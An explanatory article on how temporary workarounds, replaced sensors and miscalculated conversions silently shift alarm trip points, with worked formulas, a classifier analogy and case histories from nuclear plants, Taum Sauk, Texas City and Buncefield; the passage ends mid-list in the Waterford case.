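# How Monitoring Workarounds Invalidate Calibrated Alarm Thresholds

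## How an alarm threshold depends on its measurement

An alarm threshold, which engineers also call a setpoint, is the reading or score at which an alarm sounds or a classification changes. Nuclear plants use thresholds to start protective systems and to decide when to declare an emergency, tank operators use them to prevent overfilling, and companies that run machine-learning systems use them to flag harmful inputs. People choose each threshold for one way of measuring. If someone later replaces a sensor, or changes the software that turns a raw signal into a reading, without adjusting the threshold, the alarm may sound late, early or never.

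Suppose a radiation monitor on a plant's exhaust stack alarms at 1,000 units. The monitor fails, and the maintenance crew fits a temporary replacement so that the plant can keep running. The replacement reads 30% low, so it shows 70 when the true value is 100. Nobody updates the procedure, so operators still act at a reading of 1,000. But the display now reaches 1,000 only when the true value is 1,000 / 0.7, or about 1,429. That is the effective trip point, the true value at which the alarm sounds, regardless of the threshold written in the procedure.

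How much the extra 429 units matter depends on how the 1,000 was chosen. According to ISA (2000), the automation engineers' standards society, engineers choose safety setpoints so that a dangerous excursion ends before the plant passes a safety limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the usual derivation in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). Engineers start from an analytical limit, the value by which the safety analysis assumes that protective action has begun. They then place the setpoint far enough short of that limit to cover everything that could make the instrument channel read wrong. Under the standard that the NRC guide endorses, estimates of random error should bound the error with 95% probability at 95% confidence.

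Suppose the analytical limit in the invented plant is 1,100, which is 100 units above the alarm threshold. The original monitor could read up to 9% low and still alarm in time. The replacement alarms 329 units past the limit. The engineers' calculation is still correct for the original monitor, but it doesn't apply to the replacement.

### The measurement chain

The crew changed the *measuring chain*, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines in its international vocabulary of metrology as the elements that form a single signal path from a sensor to an output. One example in the entry is a mechanical pressure gauge, which consists of a Bourdon tube (a curved tube that straightens under pressure), a system of levers, two gears and a dial. Replacing one gear with another that has fewer teeth would change the reading at the same pressure.

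Here, "measurement chain" has the slightly wider sense of everything between the quantity of interest and the number that someone compares with the threshold. It includes the sensor's position, the software, the display and the conversion factor, which is the number that turns a detector's raw signal into the unit of the threshold. The conversion factor is easy to forget because it isn't visible on the equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for utilities, points out in *Lessons Learned from Issues Affecting Radiation Monitors* (2023) that some detectors need an individual factor. A technician can therefore fit a sound new detector of the same model and still get a wrong reading if the old detector's factor is still in the database.

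JCGM defines calibration as an operation that, "under specified conditions", relates known values of a quantity to an instrument's indications and then uses that relation to obtain a value from an indication. The argument that follows depends mainly on the qualification about conditions.

For many instruments a straight line describes the relation well enough. Let $q$ be the true value and $r$ the reading:

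$$r = a + bq$$

Here $a$ is the offset, the reading when the true value is zero, and $b$ is the gain, the rise in the reading per unit of true value. If engineers want an alarm at the true value $q^*$, they set the threshold at $t = a + bq^*$. Now somebody changes the chain, and the new relation is $r = a' + b'q$. The alarm still sounds when $r = t$, so the effective trip point is

$$q_{trip} = \frac{t - a'}{b'}$$

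With $t = 1{,}000$, $a' = 0$ and $b' = 0.7$ this gives the 1,429 of the invented plant.

When an instrument has several thresholds, a gain error moves every trip point by the same ratio, $b/b'$ (if the offset is zero throughout). An offset error moves them all by the same amount, so the proportional error is largest at the lowest threshold. If a monitor has thresholds at 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and its replacement reads 50 units low everywhere, the alarms will sound at 150, 1,050 and 10,050. The lowest alarm then sounds 50% above its intended level, and the highest 0.5% above.

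A replacement gauge that reads low shifts the alarm point more than one that reads high by the same percentage. If the alarm is set at 1,000, a gauge that reads 30% high triggers it at a true value of 769, a shift of 231, while one that reads 30% low delays it until 1,429, a shift of 429. A gauge that reads 50% low doubles the trip point, and one that reads 90% low raises it to ten times the intended value. This assumes an alarm on a rising quantity. For an alarm on a falling quantity, such as a low tank level, a gauge that reads high delays the alarm and one that reads low triggers it early.

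When the relation is a curve, the same reasoning holds, but one must solve for where the new curve crosses $t$. If the curve flattens near the top of the range, a small error in the reading there produces a large error in the estimate of the true value.

### Four outcomes

The table keeps the threshold at 1,000 and varies the chain. The original monitor reads true.

| Change to the chain | Reading at true value $q$ | True value at which the alarm sounds |
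|---|---|---|
| None | $q$ | 1,000 |
| Replacement reads 30% low | $0.7q$ | 1,429 (late) |
| Replacement reads 30% high | $1.3q$ | 769 (early) |
| Display stops at 900 | $q$, up to 900 | Never |
| Detector also picks up a neighbouring pipe, $z$ | $q + z$ | $1{,}000 - z$ |

The obvious danger is a late alarm, which can happen when a detector reads low. In one event that EPRI collected, technicians reloaded an out-of-date database and left a stack monitor's high-range detector reading 30.5% low, though that plant used the detector to estimate the public's dose and not to determine the emergency class.

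Alarms that sound too early can also cause harm. In another of the events, a plant's gas monitor read 69 to 76% high, so it would have reached any threshold at 57 to 59% of the intended value. Staff could then have declared a more serious emergency than conditions warranted, which emergency planners call over-classification, and told people outside the plant to shelter or evacuate unnecessarily. Under-classification is the opposite error.

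The formula is misleading for the silent alarm. If the display stops at 900, $(t - a')/b'$ still gives 1,000, but no true value can produce a reading of $t$. The formula therefore needs a separate check that $t$ is within the range the instrument can display. NRC's *Emergency Action Level Thresholds Outside the Range of Radiation Monitors* (2013) reports the same problem at plants that kept their monitors but adopted new thresholds, some ten or more times higher than the monitors could display.

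The last row of the table differs from the others because the alarm no longer has a single trip point. It sounds at a true value of 1,000 when the neighbouring pipe is clean, at 600 when that pipe contributes 400, and at zero when it contributes 1,000. No correction to $t$ can fix this, because the right correction depends on $z$, which nobody is measuring. EPRI mentions a similar real case, in which a detector beside a process line lacked the collimation that would have kept out background radiation. In the extreme case, the new sensor does not respond to $q$ at all, so the alarm keeps its old label but monitors something else.

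### The same argument for a classifier

A machine-learning classifier gives each case a score, and a threshold on the score determines which cases raise an alarm. The score is used to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an input is harmful, so there is no true value at which the alarm sounds. Instead, the threshold is described by two rates: the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm (the false-positive rate) and the share of harmful cases that do.

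In another invented example, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3.5 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The operators set the threshold at 2.33. About 1% of harmless cases score higher than that. The threshold is 1.17 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the alarm catches 88% of harmful cases.

Then the operators change the configuration, perhaps by truncating long inputs to save computing time, which removes some harmful material near the end. The mean score for harmful cases drops to 2.5, only 0.17 standard deviations above the threshold, and the alarm now catches 57% of them, down from 88%. The false-positive rate is still 1%, because the scores for harmless cases haven't changed.

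In both the plant and the classifier, the threshold stayed the same while its meaning changed, but only the plant can fully recover its old protection by adjusting the threshold. Once somebody knows about the 30%, the plant can do this by lowering its threshold to 700. A threshold of 1.33 would let the classifier catch 88% again, but its false-positive rate would rise to about 9%, because the change moved the two groups of scores closer together and adjusting the threshold can't undo that.

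### Workarounds, bypasses and other causes

A workaround here is a temporary substitute for the normal way of measuring, or an adjustment to it, that people use to keep operating. The temporary stack monitor is an example. NRC's *Operator Workarounds* (2002), a nuclear inspection procedure, describes workarounds as actions operators take to compensate for a degraded or non-conforming condition that complicates the running of equipment. That definition also covers workarounds with valves and pumps, but it counts only what operators do.

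A bypass is the deliberate disabling of a sensor, alarm or protective action, usually for maintenance or testing. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary*, which draws on the process-industry safety standard IEC 61511, lists override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting as synonyms. The people who set up a bypass at least know that the alarm is off. IEC 61511, as quoted in Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky*, requires compensating measures during that period. These are whatever people do in place of the monitor that is out of service, such as taking samples by hand.

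The compensatory measure is also a measurement, with its own offset and gain, and it adds a delay. Suppose a technician samples the stack every four hours while the true value climbs by 100 units an hour. The value can pass the alarm threshold of 1,000 just after one sample and be near 1,400 by the next. Even with an accurate laboratory instrument, the effective trip point is between 1,000 and 1,400, depending on how soon a sample is taken after the value passes 1,000.

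Permanently replacing part of the measurement chain can cause exactly the same error as a workaround, but a design change normally brings a review, which gives somebody a chance to recalculate the threshold. In 2002 the NRC warned its inspectors about workarounds that a plant has formalised as the long-term fix and may therefore no longer track as workarounds. These are as permanent as design changes but may never have been reviewed like one.

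Electropedia's *drift* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, describes drift as a generally slow and continuous change in an instrument's indication that is unrelated to any change in the quantity it measures. Engineers expect drift and allow for it. One specification in the NRC guide gives a drift of 0.25% of an instrument's calibrated span per six months, for an instrument that runs 24 months between calibrations. Adding the four periods gives 1%, while combining them as independent random errors, by the square root of the sum of squares, gives 0.5%. Specialists have argued over which is right. Both figures are far smaller than a 30% step on the day a crew swaps a monitor, and drift allowances were not meant to cover such a step. NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation* recounts that strict reporting rules produced so many event reports that the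 agency took up drift as a generic safety issue.

Finally, some thresholds are wrong from the start. If an engineer misplaces a decimal point or picks a value that the instrument cannot display, the alarm would fail on the first day, even with every component in its original state. The effect on operators may be the same as with a workaround, but the remedy is different. Engineers can find this kind of error by checking the original calculation, but that check will never reveal a workaround, because the original calculation is still correct.

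### Why the error stays hidden

In normal operation the stack in the invented plant runs at about 20 units, and the temporary monitor shows 14. If ordinary readings vary between 10 and 30, a reading of 14 gives operators no reason to suspect an error. At a true value of 1,000 the monitor would read 300 units low, but the plant may go decades without reaching 1,000. A replacement that reads 30% high would show 26 in normal operation, which would also look ordinary. A pure gain error is proportional to the true value, so it is smallest at the low levels where the plant normally runs. A large offset is easier to notice, as is any error when a second, unaltered monitor runs beside the first.

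Periodic tests can miss a faulty detector. Technicians record the setpoint they find at each test, and the NRC guide calls for an immediate evaluation if it is too high or too low to fall within a tolerance band. But if they inject an electrical signal downstream of the detector, they confirm only that the alarm sounds when the reading is 1,000, which is also true of the faulty replacement. Exposing the detector to a radioactive source of known strength does test the sensor, provided that the expected response is right. For the gas monitor that read 69 to 76% high, staff had miscalculated the expected response and then adjusted the channel to match it. According to EPRI, dose assessments were inaccurate from January 2011 to February 2022.

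NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), a chapter of guidance for inspectors, accepts as reasonable the assumption that equipment, once shown to be operable, remains so unless there is information to the contrary. It is hard to see how a plant could run otherwise, since nobody can retest everything continuously. But if an alarm has the wrong gain, there may be no sign of the problem until an emergency.

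The classifier has a statistical version of the same problem. Suppose it handles 100,000 cases a day, of which 100 are harmful. Before the configuration change, it raises about 1,087 alarms a day, 999 false and 88 true. Afterwards, it raises about 1,056. It now misses 31 more harmful cases a day, but the daily number of alarms falls by only 3%, about as much as it varies by chance from day to day.

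## Level gauges and temporary fixes, 1979 to 2005

On 22 June 1979 the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse told the NRC that the water-level gauges on its steam generators could read too high during an accident. A steam generator is a vessel in which hot water from the reactor boils other water into steam for the turbine. If the vessel runs low, it stops carrying heat away from the reactor, so a low reading shuts the reactor down and starts extra feedwater pumps. A gauge that reads high delays both actions. That August, NRC's *Bulletin 79-21* (1979) required every operating plant with a pressurised-water reactor, the type that has steam generators, to examine its level gauges.

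### Heat in the reference leg

The gauge compares the pressure near the bottom of the steam generator with the pressure at the foot of the reference leg, an external pipe that stays full of water to a fixed height. The difference grows as the water level in the steam generator falls. To turn that difference into a level, engineers have to assume a density for the water in the reference leg.

The assumption fails if a steam or feedwater pipe breaks inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Escaping steam heats the reference leg, the water in it expands, and a column of the same height now weighs less. The pressure difference shrinks, just as it would if the vessel had filled up, and the display rises. Let $H$ be the height of the reference leg, $\rho_0$ the density of its water at calibration and $\rho$ the density after heating, and let $\rho_w$ and $\rho_s$ be the densities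 of the water and steam in the vessel. The gauge then reads high by

$$\Delta L = H\,\frac{\rho_0 - \rho}{\rho_w - \rho_s}$$

The true level doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so this is an offset error. For a reference leg 1.1 times as tall as the gauge's range, heated from 90°F to 280°F, ordinary steam-table densities give an error of about 10% of the range. That agrees with the corrections Westinghouse sent to its customers, which Dean, Foley and Hennick, in *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-21*, reprint:

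| Highest containment temperature before the reactor shuts down | Gauge reads high by (% of its range) |
|---|---|
| 90°F | 0 |
| 200°F | 4 |
| 280°F | 10 |
| 320°F | 13 |
| 400°F | 20 |

Suppose a plant shuts down when its water level gauge reads 15% (an invented figure). With the containment at 280°F, the plant doesn't shut down until the true level falls to 5%. At 400°F, the gauge still reads 20% when the water reaches the bottom of its range, so the shutdown signal never comes.

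Westinghouse recommended raising the shutdown threshold by up to 10% of the range, enough to cover temperatures up to 280°F. For higher temperatures it relied on containment pressure, which its analyses of typical plants showed would trigger a separate protective signal before the temperature reached 280°F. In normal operation, when the reference leg is cool, the higher threshold shuts the invented plant down at a true level of 25%. This is closer to the plant's usual level, so a harmless dip is more likely to cause a shutdown.

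The NRC asked plants to verify that every threshold derived from a level gauge would still trigger the required action across the full range of temperatures, including those of an accident. A plant that made a temporary correction had to describe the permanent one and give a timetable for it. Plants also had to tell operators in the emergency procedures how large the error could become and keep correction tables or curves within reach, because operators would have to correct the displayed level by hand after an accident. At 400°F, for instance, operators needed an indicated level of at least 21%, according to Westinghouse, to be sure that the water was above the bottom of the gauge's range. That figure did not account for boiling in the reference leg, which Westinghouse warned could briefly cause a large error after a steam generator lost pressure.

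By 1986, Dean and colleagues listed the bulletin as closed for every plant that had to act on it. The only plants that needed no corrective action were two reactors that had shut down indefinitely and Haddam Neck in Connecticut. The gauge error came from accident conditions rather than from a workaround. The calibration was correct for a cool building, but the accident that the alarm was meant to detect would have heated the building.

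Another misleading indication had contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the command to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

### Taum Sauk: a full reservoir that read four feet low

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri pumps water to a reservoir on a mountain ridge, then releases it through turbines to generate electricity. Early on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir, the rockfill dam gave way, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the plant, sent a team to investigate. Its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) contains enough surveyed elevations to reconstruct why neither the normal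 pump shutoff nor its backup worked.

A ten-foot concrete wall ran along the top of the dam. Its builders set the top of the wall at an elevation of 1,599 feet, but the dam's rockfill settled unevenly, and by 2005 the top of the lowest panel, number 72, was at 1,596.99 feet. The reservoir had no spillway, so any excess water would flow over that panel first.

A year earlier, a repair had already halved the margin below panel 72. In autumn 2004 the plant's owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks and replaced all its level instruments. The old staff gauge, a scale on the wall that people read by eye, had sunk about a foot along with the wall. According to AmerenUE, the water had therefore been at about 1,595 when the gauge read 1,596. The new instruments showed true elevations, but the company kept 1,596 as the normal full level, so the water now stopped one foot below the lowest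 panel instead of two. Replacing the gauge had raised the effective trip point, because the old number had been safe partly due to the old gauge's error. The remaining foot also had to allow for noise in the new pressure sensors, which a representative of their manufacturer put at up to 0.58 feet either way.

#### Sensors that moved uphill

The sensors sat at an elevation of 1,500 feet, in a plastic pipe that ran down the sloping inner face of the dam. Each measured the pressure of the water above it, which gives the water's depth. Adding that depth to 1,500 feet gives the reservoir level. Fasteners held the pipe to two steel cables rather than to the slope itself, and the builders had anchored the cables only at the top and bottom. When fasteners failed, the pipe bowed sideways and its lower end slid up the slope. A sensor that has risen one foot has one foot less water above it, so the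 display reads one foot low.

FERC calculated that a 5-foot sideways bow along a 100-foot stretch of pipe would raise the sensors by 0.44 feet, a 12-foot bow by 2.3 feet, and a 15-foot bow by 3.63 feet. Tripling the bow from 5 to 15 feet multiplies the error by about eight, so a small error was a poor guide to how large it might be a month later.

The first sign came on 25 September 2005, when winds from the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall and cut gullies up to a foot deep at its base. Two days later the plant superintendent saw the water about four inches from the top of the wall while the display showed 1,596. One of the three sensors was reading a foot higher than the others. Staff removed it from the average and programmed the computer to add 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two.

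The sensor they removed may have been the accurate one. If 1,596.0 feet was the average of all three sensors, two read 1,595.67 and the third, the one they removed, read 1,596.67. If the superintendent was looking at panel 72, four inches below its top is 1,596.66, which nearly matches the third sensor. But his email gives the average without that sensor as 1,596.2, and removing the highest value can't raise an average. The readings must therefore come from different moments, and the match may be a coincidence.

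In the first week of October an inspection found the broken fasteners and the bowed pipe. AmerenUE staff understood that a bowed pipe makes the display read low. On 7 October they lowered the last pump's shutoff reading from 1,596 to 1,594 feet and planned to fasten the pipe properly later.

The arithmetic was reasonable. With the stop at 1,594, still water could reach panel 72 only if the display read more than 2.99 feet low. FERC's comparison with a separate pressure sensor in the plant's water conduit showed that the display was within about a foot of the true level in the second half of November. But the staff had made a fixed allowance for an error that could grow without warning. They checked the display against the staff gauge once a week, while the plant often refilled the reservoir overnight. The company had the repair parts by 23 November, but it had trouble scheduling a diver and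 put the work off until spring. The Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems* quotes no engineering analysis to support continued operation. It cites an Ameren vice president as saying that managers had thought the temporary fixes were enough.

In December the pipe moved again. On the 11th the display rose 0.17 feet in 20 minutes, when two pumps should have raised the water nearly three feet. At 23:20 on the 13th, with both pumps running, the display fell 1.5 feet within a minute, possibly because several fasteners came loose at once. The control computer recorded the rate of change but had no alarm for impossible rates. By the next morning the display was about four feet low, so the stop at 1,594 corresponded to a true level of about 1,598, a foot above panel 72.

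#### Probes above the wall

The backup was two metal probes that signaled when water touched them. AmerenUE's field notes from November 2004 list them at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either one could stop the pumps. The normal full level was also 1,596.0 feet, so the water was supposed to reach the lower probe each morning, and on 30 November that probe tripped a pump.

The next day a consulting engineer added a delay, so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before it counted. He also wrote that he had been at the reservoir to raise the probes to 1,596.5, but he later said that plant workers made all the physical changes. A drawing from that December shows the probes at 1,596.7 and 1,596.9. In February 2005 he changed the logic so that both high-level probes had to be wet. He had made the same change to the low-level probes, apparently because they were causing false trips, and he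 later guessed that he had changed the high-level pair to match.

On 30 September 2005, staff measured the probes and found them 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall, at about 1,597.42 and 1,597.67 feet. FERC could not establish when the probes had reached that height. The wall beside them stood at about 1,598 feet, so both would have looked safely below the top from there. But Panel 72, elsewhere on the ring, was a foot lower, so even the lower probe was 5 inches above the top of that panel.

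When both probes must be wet, the trip point is the height of the upper probe plus the water's rise during the delay. One pump raises this reservoir by about 0.06 feet (three quarters of an inch) a minute, which puts the trip point at 1,597.73 feet. The table compares the stops at different dates.

| Stop | True level at which it acts (feet) | Relative to panel 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop before the 2004 repair | 1,595.0 | 2.0 below |
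| Normal stop after the repair, display correct | 1,596.0 | 1.0 below |
| Normal stop on 14 December 2005, display 4 feet low | 1,598.0 | 1.0 above |
| Probes at their first height, either one sufficient, no delay | 1,596.0 | 1.0 below |
| Probes at the height in the drawing, both required, 60-second delay | 1,596.96 | 0.03 below |
| Probes on 14 December 2005, both required, 60-second delay | 1,597.73 | 0.7 above |

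On the morning of the failure, one pump stopped at 4:43, as programmed, but the other kept running. FERC estimated that the water reached the top of panel 72 at about 4:55. The water peaked at about 1,597.7 feet, but the display never read above 1,593.72, which was 0.28 feet below the normal stop. The lower probe was under water, but the system did not log its signal and would not act on that probe alone. The log had no entry for the upper probe, so the investigators concluded that it had stayed dry. Some 10 million gallons went over the wall in 21 minutes and eroded the rockfill at its foot until a section of the dam failed.

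Under the original logic, either probe alone would have stopped the pump at about 1,597.4 feet. That would have been too late to prevent overflow at panel 72, but surveyed points in the section that collapsed stood at 1,597.39 and 1,597.49 feet, so without waves the water would barely have reached the top there. The dam might have survived, though waves and the flow over the lower panels make it impossible to be sure.

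A functional test in February 2005 did not reveal the fault. Contractors lowered the probes into the water and the alarm registered, and both probes still worked after the breach. The fault was the height at which the probes hung, which the test could not check because the contractors had lowered them to reach the water. The investigation also found that a mistyped name in the code would have prevented the probes from ever stopping the second pump. This made no difference on 14 December because that pump was already off.

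The broken fasteners were a mechanical failure and the weak mounting was a design fault, but they led to a flood because of the workarounds. One workaround lowered the stopping point by a fixed two feet to offset an error that kept changing, and several others made the backup less sensitive so that waves would stop tripping it. Of the three accidents in 2005, this one fits the mechanism most closely.

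### Texas City and Buncefield

On 23 March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Liquid escaped through a vent stack, the vapour ignited, and 15 people died. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the tower's level transmitter had been calibrated with an outdated density for the liquid.

The level transmitter at Texas City covered only the bottom few feet of a 170-foot tower. It weighed a submerged cylinder, which becomes lighter as liquid rises around it, and converted the loss of weight into a level using an assumed density. Once liquid covers the cylinder, the loss of weight depends only on the liquid's density. If the liquid is 80% as dense as the calibration assumes, the display can't go above 80% of its range, however full the tower is. Heating the liquid lowers its density, and therefore the reading, further. The display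 drifted slowly downwards, below ten feet, while the liquid climbed past 150 feet.

The fault was a calibration that no longer matched the tower's contents, in an instrument that could not measure an overfilled tower at all. With the correct density, the display would have stayed near the top of its range, which might have worried the operators more than a falling reading, but it still would not have shown a level of 150 feet. One high-level alarm sounded during the filling, but a second, separate high-level switch malfunctioned and did not sound. Operators had also become used to filling the tower above the prescribed level during startups, a workaround that changed their procedure but not the gauge.

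On 11 December 2005, three days before the Taum Sauk breach, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot north of London. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people, though nobody died. British regulators found that the tank's gauge had stuck and showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The alarms that depended on the gauge never sounded because its reading never reached their thresholds.

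The gauge at Buncefield had stuck more than a dozen times in the three months or so before the accident. Staff sometimes freed it by winding it up to its top position and letting it settle again. This workaround did not change the calibration or the thresholds, so the alarms would still have gone off at the right level if the gauge had moved freely. The independent high-level switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The people who installed and maintained the switch did not understand what the padlock was for and left it off, so the switch could not respond. Buncefield fits the mechanism only loosely, because the stuck gauge gave no valid reading, rather than a reading whose meaning had changed.

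### When a second alarm fails with the first

All three sites had a second high-level device, and in all three it did nothing. The usual argument for a backup makes this seem very unlikely, but it depends on the two alarms failing independently. If each alarm fails on one occasion in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail on one occasion in 10,000. If a tenth of each alarm's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail on about one occasion in 1,000. If the backup is already inoperable and nobody knows it, as at Buncefield, there is no working alarm on one occasion in 100, the same as with no backup.

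Regulators have relied on this kind of independence to keep plants running with suspect gauges. NRC (1994) describes a later reference-leg problem in boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel. Gas dissolves in the leg's water during normal operation. If reactor pressure drops quickly, the gas comes out of solution and pushes water out of the leg, and the gauge reads high, as it does when the leg is hot. The owner of Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut conservatively estimated that the worst error would be 15 to 20 feet. The reactor owners' group replied that the error would not exceed 4 inches if the piping followed the manufacturer's advice.

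In 1992 the agency let the plants keep running with better training and procedures until they could alter the hardware. One reason was that each reactor had two or four reference legs. The amount of gas in each leg depended on its own leaks and geometry, so the gauges were unlikely to be wrong by the same amount, and the agency expected operators to notice that they disagreed. It also expected the automatic systems to act before the pressure had fallen far enough for the error to matter.

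The next year, the level reading at WNP-2, a reactor in Washington state, was off by 32 inches during an ordinary reduction in pressure, and the error took two hours to appear and clear. Tests confirmed that large errors were possible. The owners' group also reported on accidents that begin when a reactor is already shut down, such as water draining from the vessel. In such an accident, the automatic systems might not act before the pressure fell. NRC then asked for hardware changes at the next cold shutdown. This evidence weakened the case for waiting, although it did not refute the argument about disagreeing gauges.

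Comparing instruments is useful only if they can fail separately. At Taum Sauk the pressure sensors shared one pipe and rose together when it bowed, so their agreement was not evidence that the pipe had stayed in place. The staff treated the sensor that disagreed as the faulty one, which is natural when two instruments agree against a third but is a mistake if those two share an error.

The probes were much more independent than that. They worked on a different principle, hung in a different pipe, and sent their signals to two different computers. A bowed pipe could not have made them fail. The connection between the two stops was the decision to keep 1,596 as the normal full level after the repair. It halved the margin of the normal stop and brought the water up to the probes every time the reservoir filled. The resulting false trips led people to raise the probes and slow them down. If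 AmerenUE had lowered the full level to a true 1,595 in 2004, the probes could have stayed at 1,596, a foot above the normal water level and a foot below the lowest panel.

A workaround can therefore defeat both the first alarm and its backup, even when they share no components. This happens when the workaround removes the space between the normal operating level and the backup, and people then adjust the backup to regain some of it. It can also happen when a workaround lets a plant run on a doubtful first alarm while everyone assumes that the backup is still as its designers left it. AmerenUE's own records already contained the numbers needed to correct this assumption at Taum Sauk. Field notes from November 2004 gave the height of panel 72, and an email of 7 October 2005, the day the company lowered the stopping point by two feet, gave the heights of the probes. Subtracting one from the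 other shows that the backup could act only after the reservoir had begun to overflow.

That day AmerenUE also planned another sensor, at 1,595.83 feet, so that staff could check the pressure sensors against it. FERC's inventory of the equipment at the time of the breach doesn't include it. The last pump was set to stop at an indicated 1,594 feet, so water at that sensor would have meant that the display was reading nearly two feet low. On 14 December, water would have reached the sensor while the level was still more than a foot below the top of panel 72, and with one pump running, the reservoir took at least a quarter of an hour to rise that foot. The sensor could have prevented the overflow only if it had been connected to the pump controls or if an operator had been watching for its signal at half past four in the morning.

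## Nuclear emergency thresholds and changed radiation monitors since 2005

In July 2005, the NRC sent nuclear plants Information Notice 2005-19, "Effect of Plant Configuration Changes on the Emergency Plan". The NRC uses information notices to tell plants about problems elsewhere, but the notices do not oblige them to act. In 2013, the NRC issued another notice about similar problems, in which plants had changed equipment or procedures without working out how the change affected the radiation readings at which they declare an emergency.

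### From a radiation reading to an emergency class

The NRC lists four classes of emergency at US nuclear plants, from least to most serious: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. An emergency action level is a predetermined plant condition or instrument reading that requires a site to declare one of these classes. Many action levels describe the state of the reactor, such as a loss of cooling. Others are readings on the monitors attached to stacks, vents and pipes through which radioactive material could escape. EPRI explains that plants include these readings to cover accidents that staff cannot readily classify from the state of the plant alone.

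For releases, the top two classes correspond to the doses people could receive beyond the site boundary. A general emergency means more than 1,000 millirem to the whole body or 5,000 to the thyroid, and a site area emergency means more than 100 or 500. A dose of 1,000 millirem (10 millisieverts) is roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years, and is the low end of the range at which the US Environmental Protection Agency advises people to shelter or evacuate.

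A monitor in a stack cannot measure those doses, because people would receive them later, outside the fence, from diluted air. Engineers have to calculate them. The detector registers $n$ counts a minute, and a conversion factor $c$ turns the count into the concentration of radioactive gas in the stack, which is the displayed reading $r = cn$. Multiplying by the air flow $F$ gives the rate of release. A model of the weather, with assumptions about which gases are present and how long the release lasts, then gives $k$, the dose at the boundary per unit of release rate. So the dose is $D = kFr$. To set a threshold for a dose $D^*$, engineers work backwards to the reading that corresponds to it:

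$$t_0 = \frac{D^*}{kF}$$

Either side of the comparison can be wrong. The procedure may contain a threshold $t$ that differs from $t_0$, or the display may show $g$ times the true concentration. The reading then reaches the threshold at a dose of

$$D_{trip} = D^* \cdot \frac{t/t_0}{g}$$

This is the effective trip point again, expressed as a dose.

During an emergency, staff also enter readings from most of these monitors into a program that projects off-site doses, and the plant uses the projections to recommend protective actions to state and local officials. A wrong conversion factor therefore causes errors in both the emergency class and the dose projection, while a wrong threshold in the procedure affects only the class.

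### Thresholds that the monitors could not reach

In 2005, Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Prairie Island in Minnesota each sent the NRC revised emergency action levels for approval. Both revisions contained alert thresholds at least ten times higher than the monitors they applied to could display. At Kewaunee these monitors measured liquid waste and gas releases, and at Prairie Island they measured liquid waste and the air vented from the spent fuel pool. The staff who developed the new levels at the two plants did not notice that the monitors could not show the values they had calculated. Kewaunee operated this way for about two years.

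No reading on those monitors would have required operators to declare an alert, though they might still have noticed a display stuck at the top of its scale and declared one on their own judgement.

The Crystal River plant in Florida made a similar mistake in 2010 with its threshold for a general emergency, which was above the usable range of the monitors on two buildings. When staff looked for the cause, they also found that the mid-range instrument's response was not linear above two thirds of full scale, and that the monitor would switch to an automatic purge mode before it reached the threshold. Moving the threshold to three quarters of full scale, for example, would have put it on the display but left it in the nonlinear region. A range check therefore has to use the range over which the instrument measures properly, which can be much narrower than its full scale.

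The NRC reported that investigators at some of these three plants generally blamed poor control of the threshold calculations and poor training. The people responsible did not know enough about how the monitors worked.

Prairie Island later had a different kind of gap, when one of its radiation detectors was out of service from July 2011 to May 2012. During those ten months, no release, however large, could have tripped a threshold on that detector, so any protection that depended on it had to come from a compensatory measure.

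Calvert Cliffs in Maryland replaced the radiation monitors on Unit 2's main steam lines, which carry steam from the steam generators towards the turbine. If a steam generator tube leaks, radioactive water from the reactor can get into that steam. Staff recognised that the new monitors needed new thresholds, but they miscalculated the ones they set for an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. The errors could have led the plant to declare a more serious emergency class than conditions warranted.

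Recalculating a threshold after a measurement changes can itself introduce an error, as it did at this plant. According to EPRI, the plant concluded that its leaders had not revised the threshold as rigorously as the possible consequences warranted.

### Waterford: an old database and an untouched detector

A gas monitor at Waterford 3, a reactor in Louisiana owned by Entergy, read 69 to 76% high for eleven years. It measured the exhaust from the condenser, where steam turns back into water after passing through the turbine.

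Technicians test such a detector with a radioactive source that decays, so the correct test reading falls from year to year. When Waterford replaced detectors in this monitor, staff calculated the expected test readings from the original ones but did not allow for the decay correctly. The expected readings were too high, so the new detectors appeared to read low, and the plant adjusted them upwards.

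If the source was caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30.17 years, ignoring 23 to 25 years of decay would produce an error of this size. That would roughly fit a source as old as the plant, which opened in 1985. Rounding the half-life to 30 years would have changed the expected reading by only about 0.4% after 30 years.

On this monitor, a threshold meant for 1,000 millirem would have tripped at about 570 to 590 millirem. According to NRC's *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2023), the plant missed a chance to avoid this in 2009, when somebody questioned how to calibrate a replacement detector of the same type on its stack monitor. The plant added text to a desk guide but did not require anyone to revise the calibration procedures, so the guide and the procedures gave conflicting directions. The plant found the error in January 2022, after questions about its records of calibration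 sources.

While correcting the first error, Waterford set up a second one, this time in the stack monitor.

- In June 2005 the plant had replaced the stack monitor's high-range detector. The conversion factor should have matched the new detector's sensitivity.
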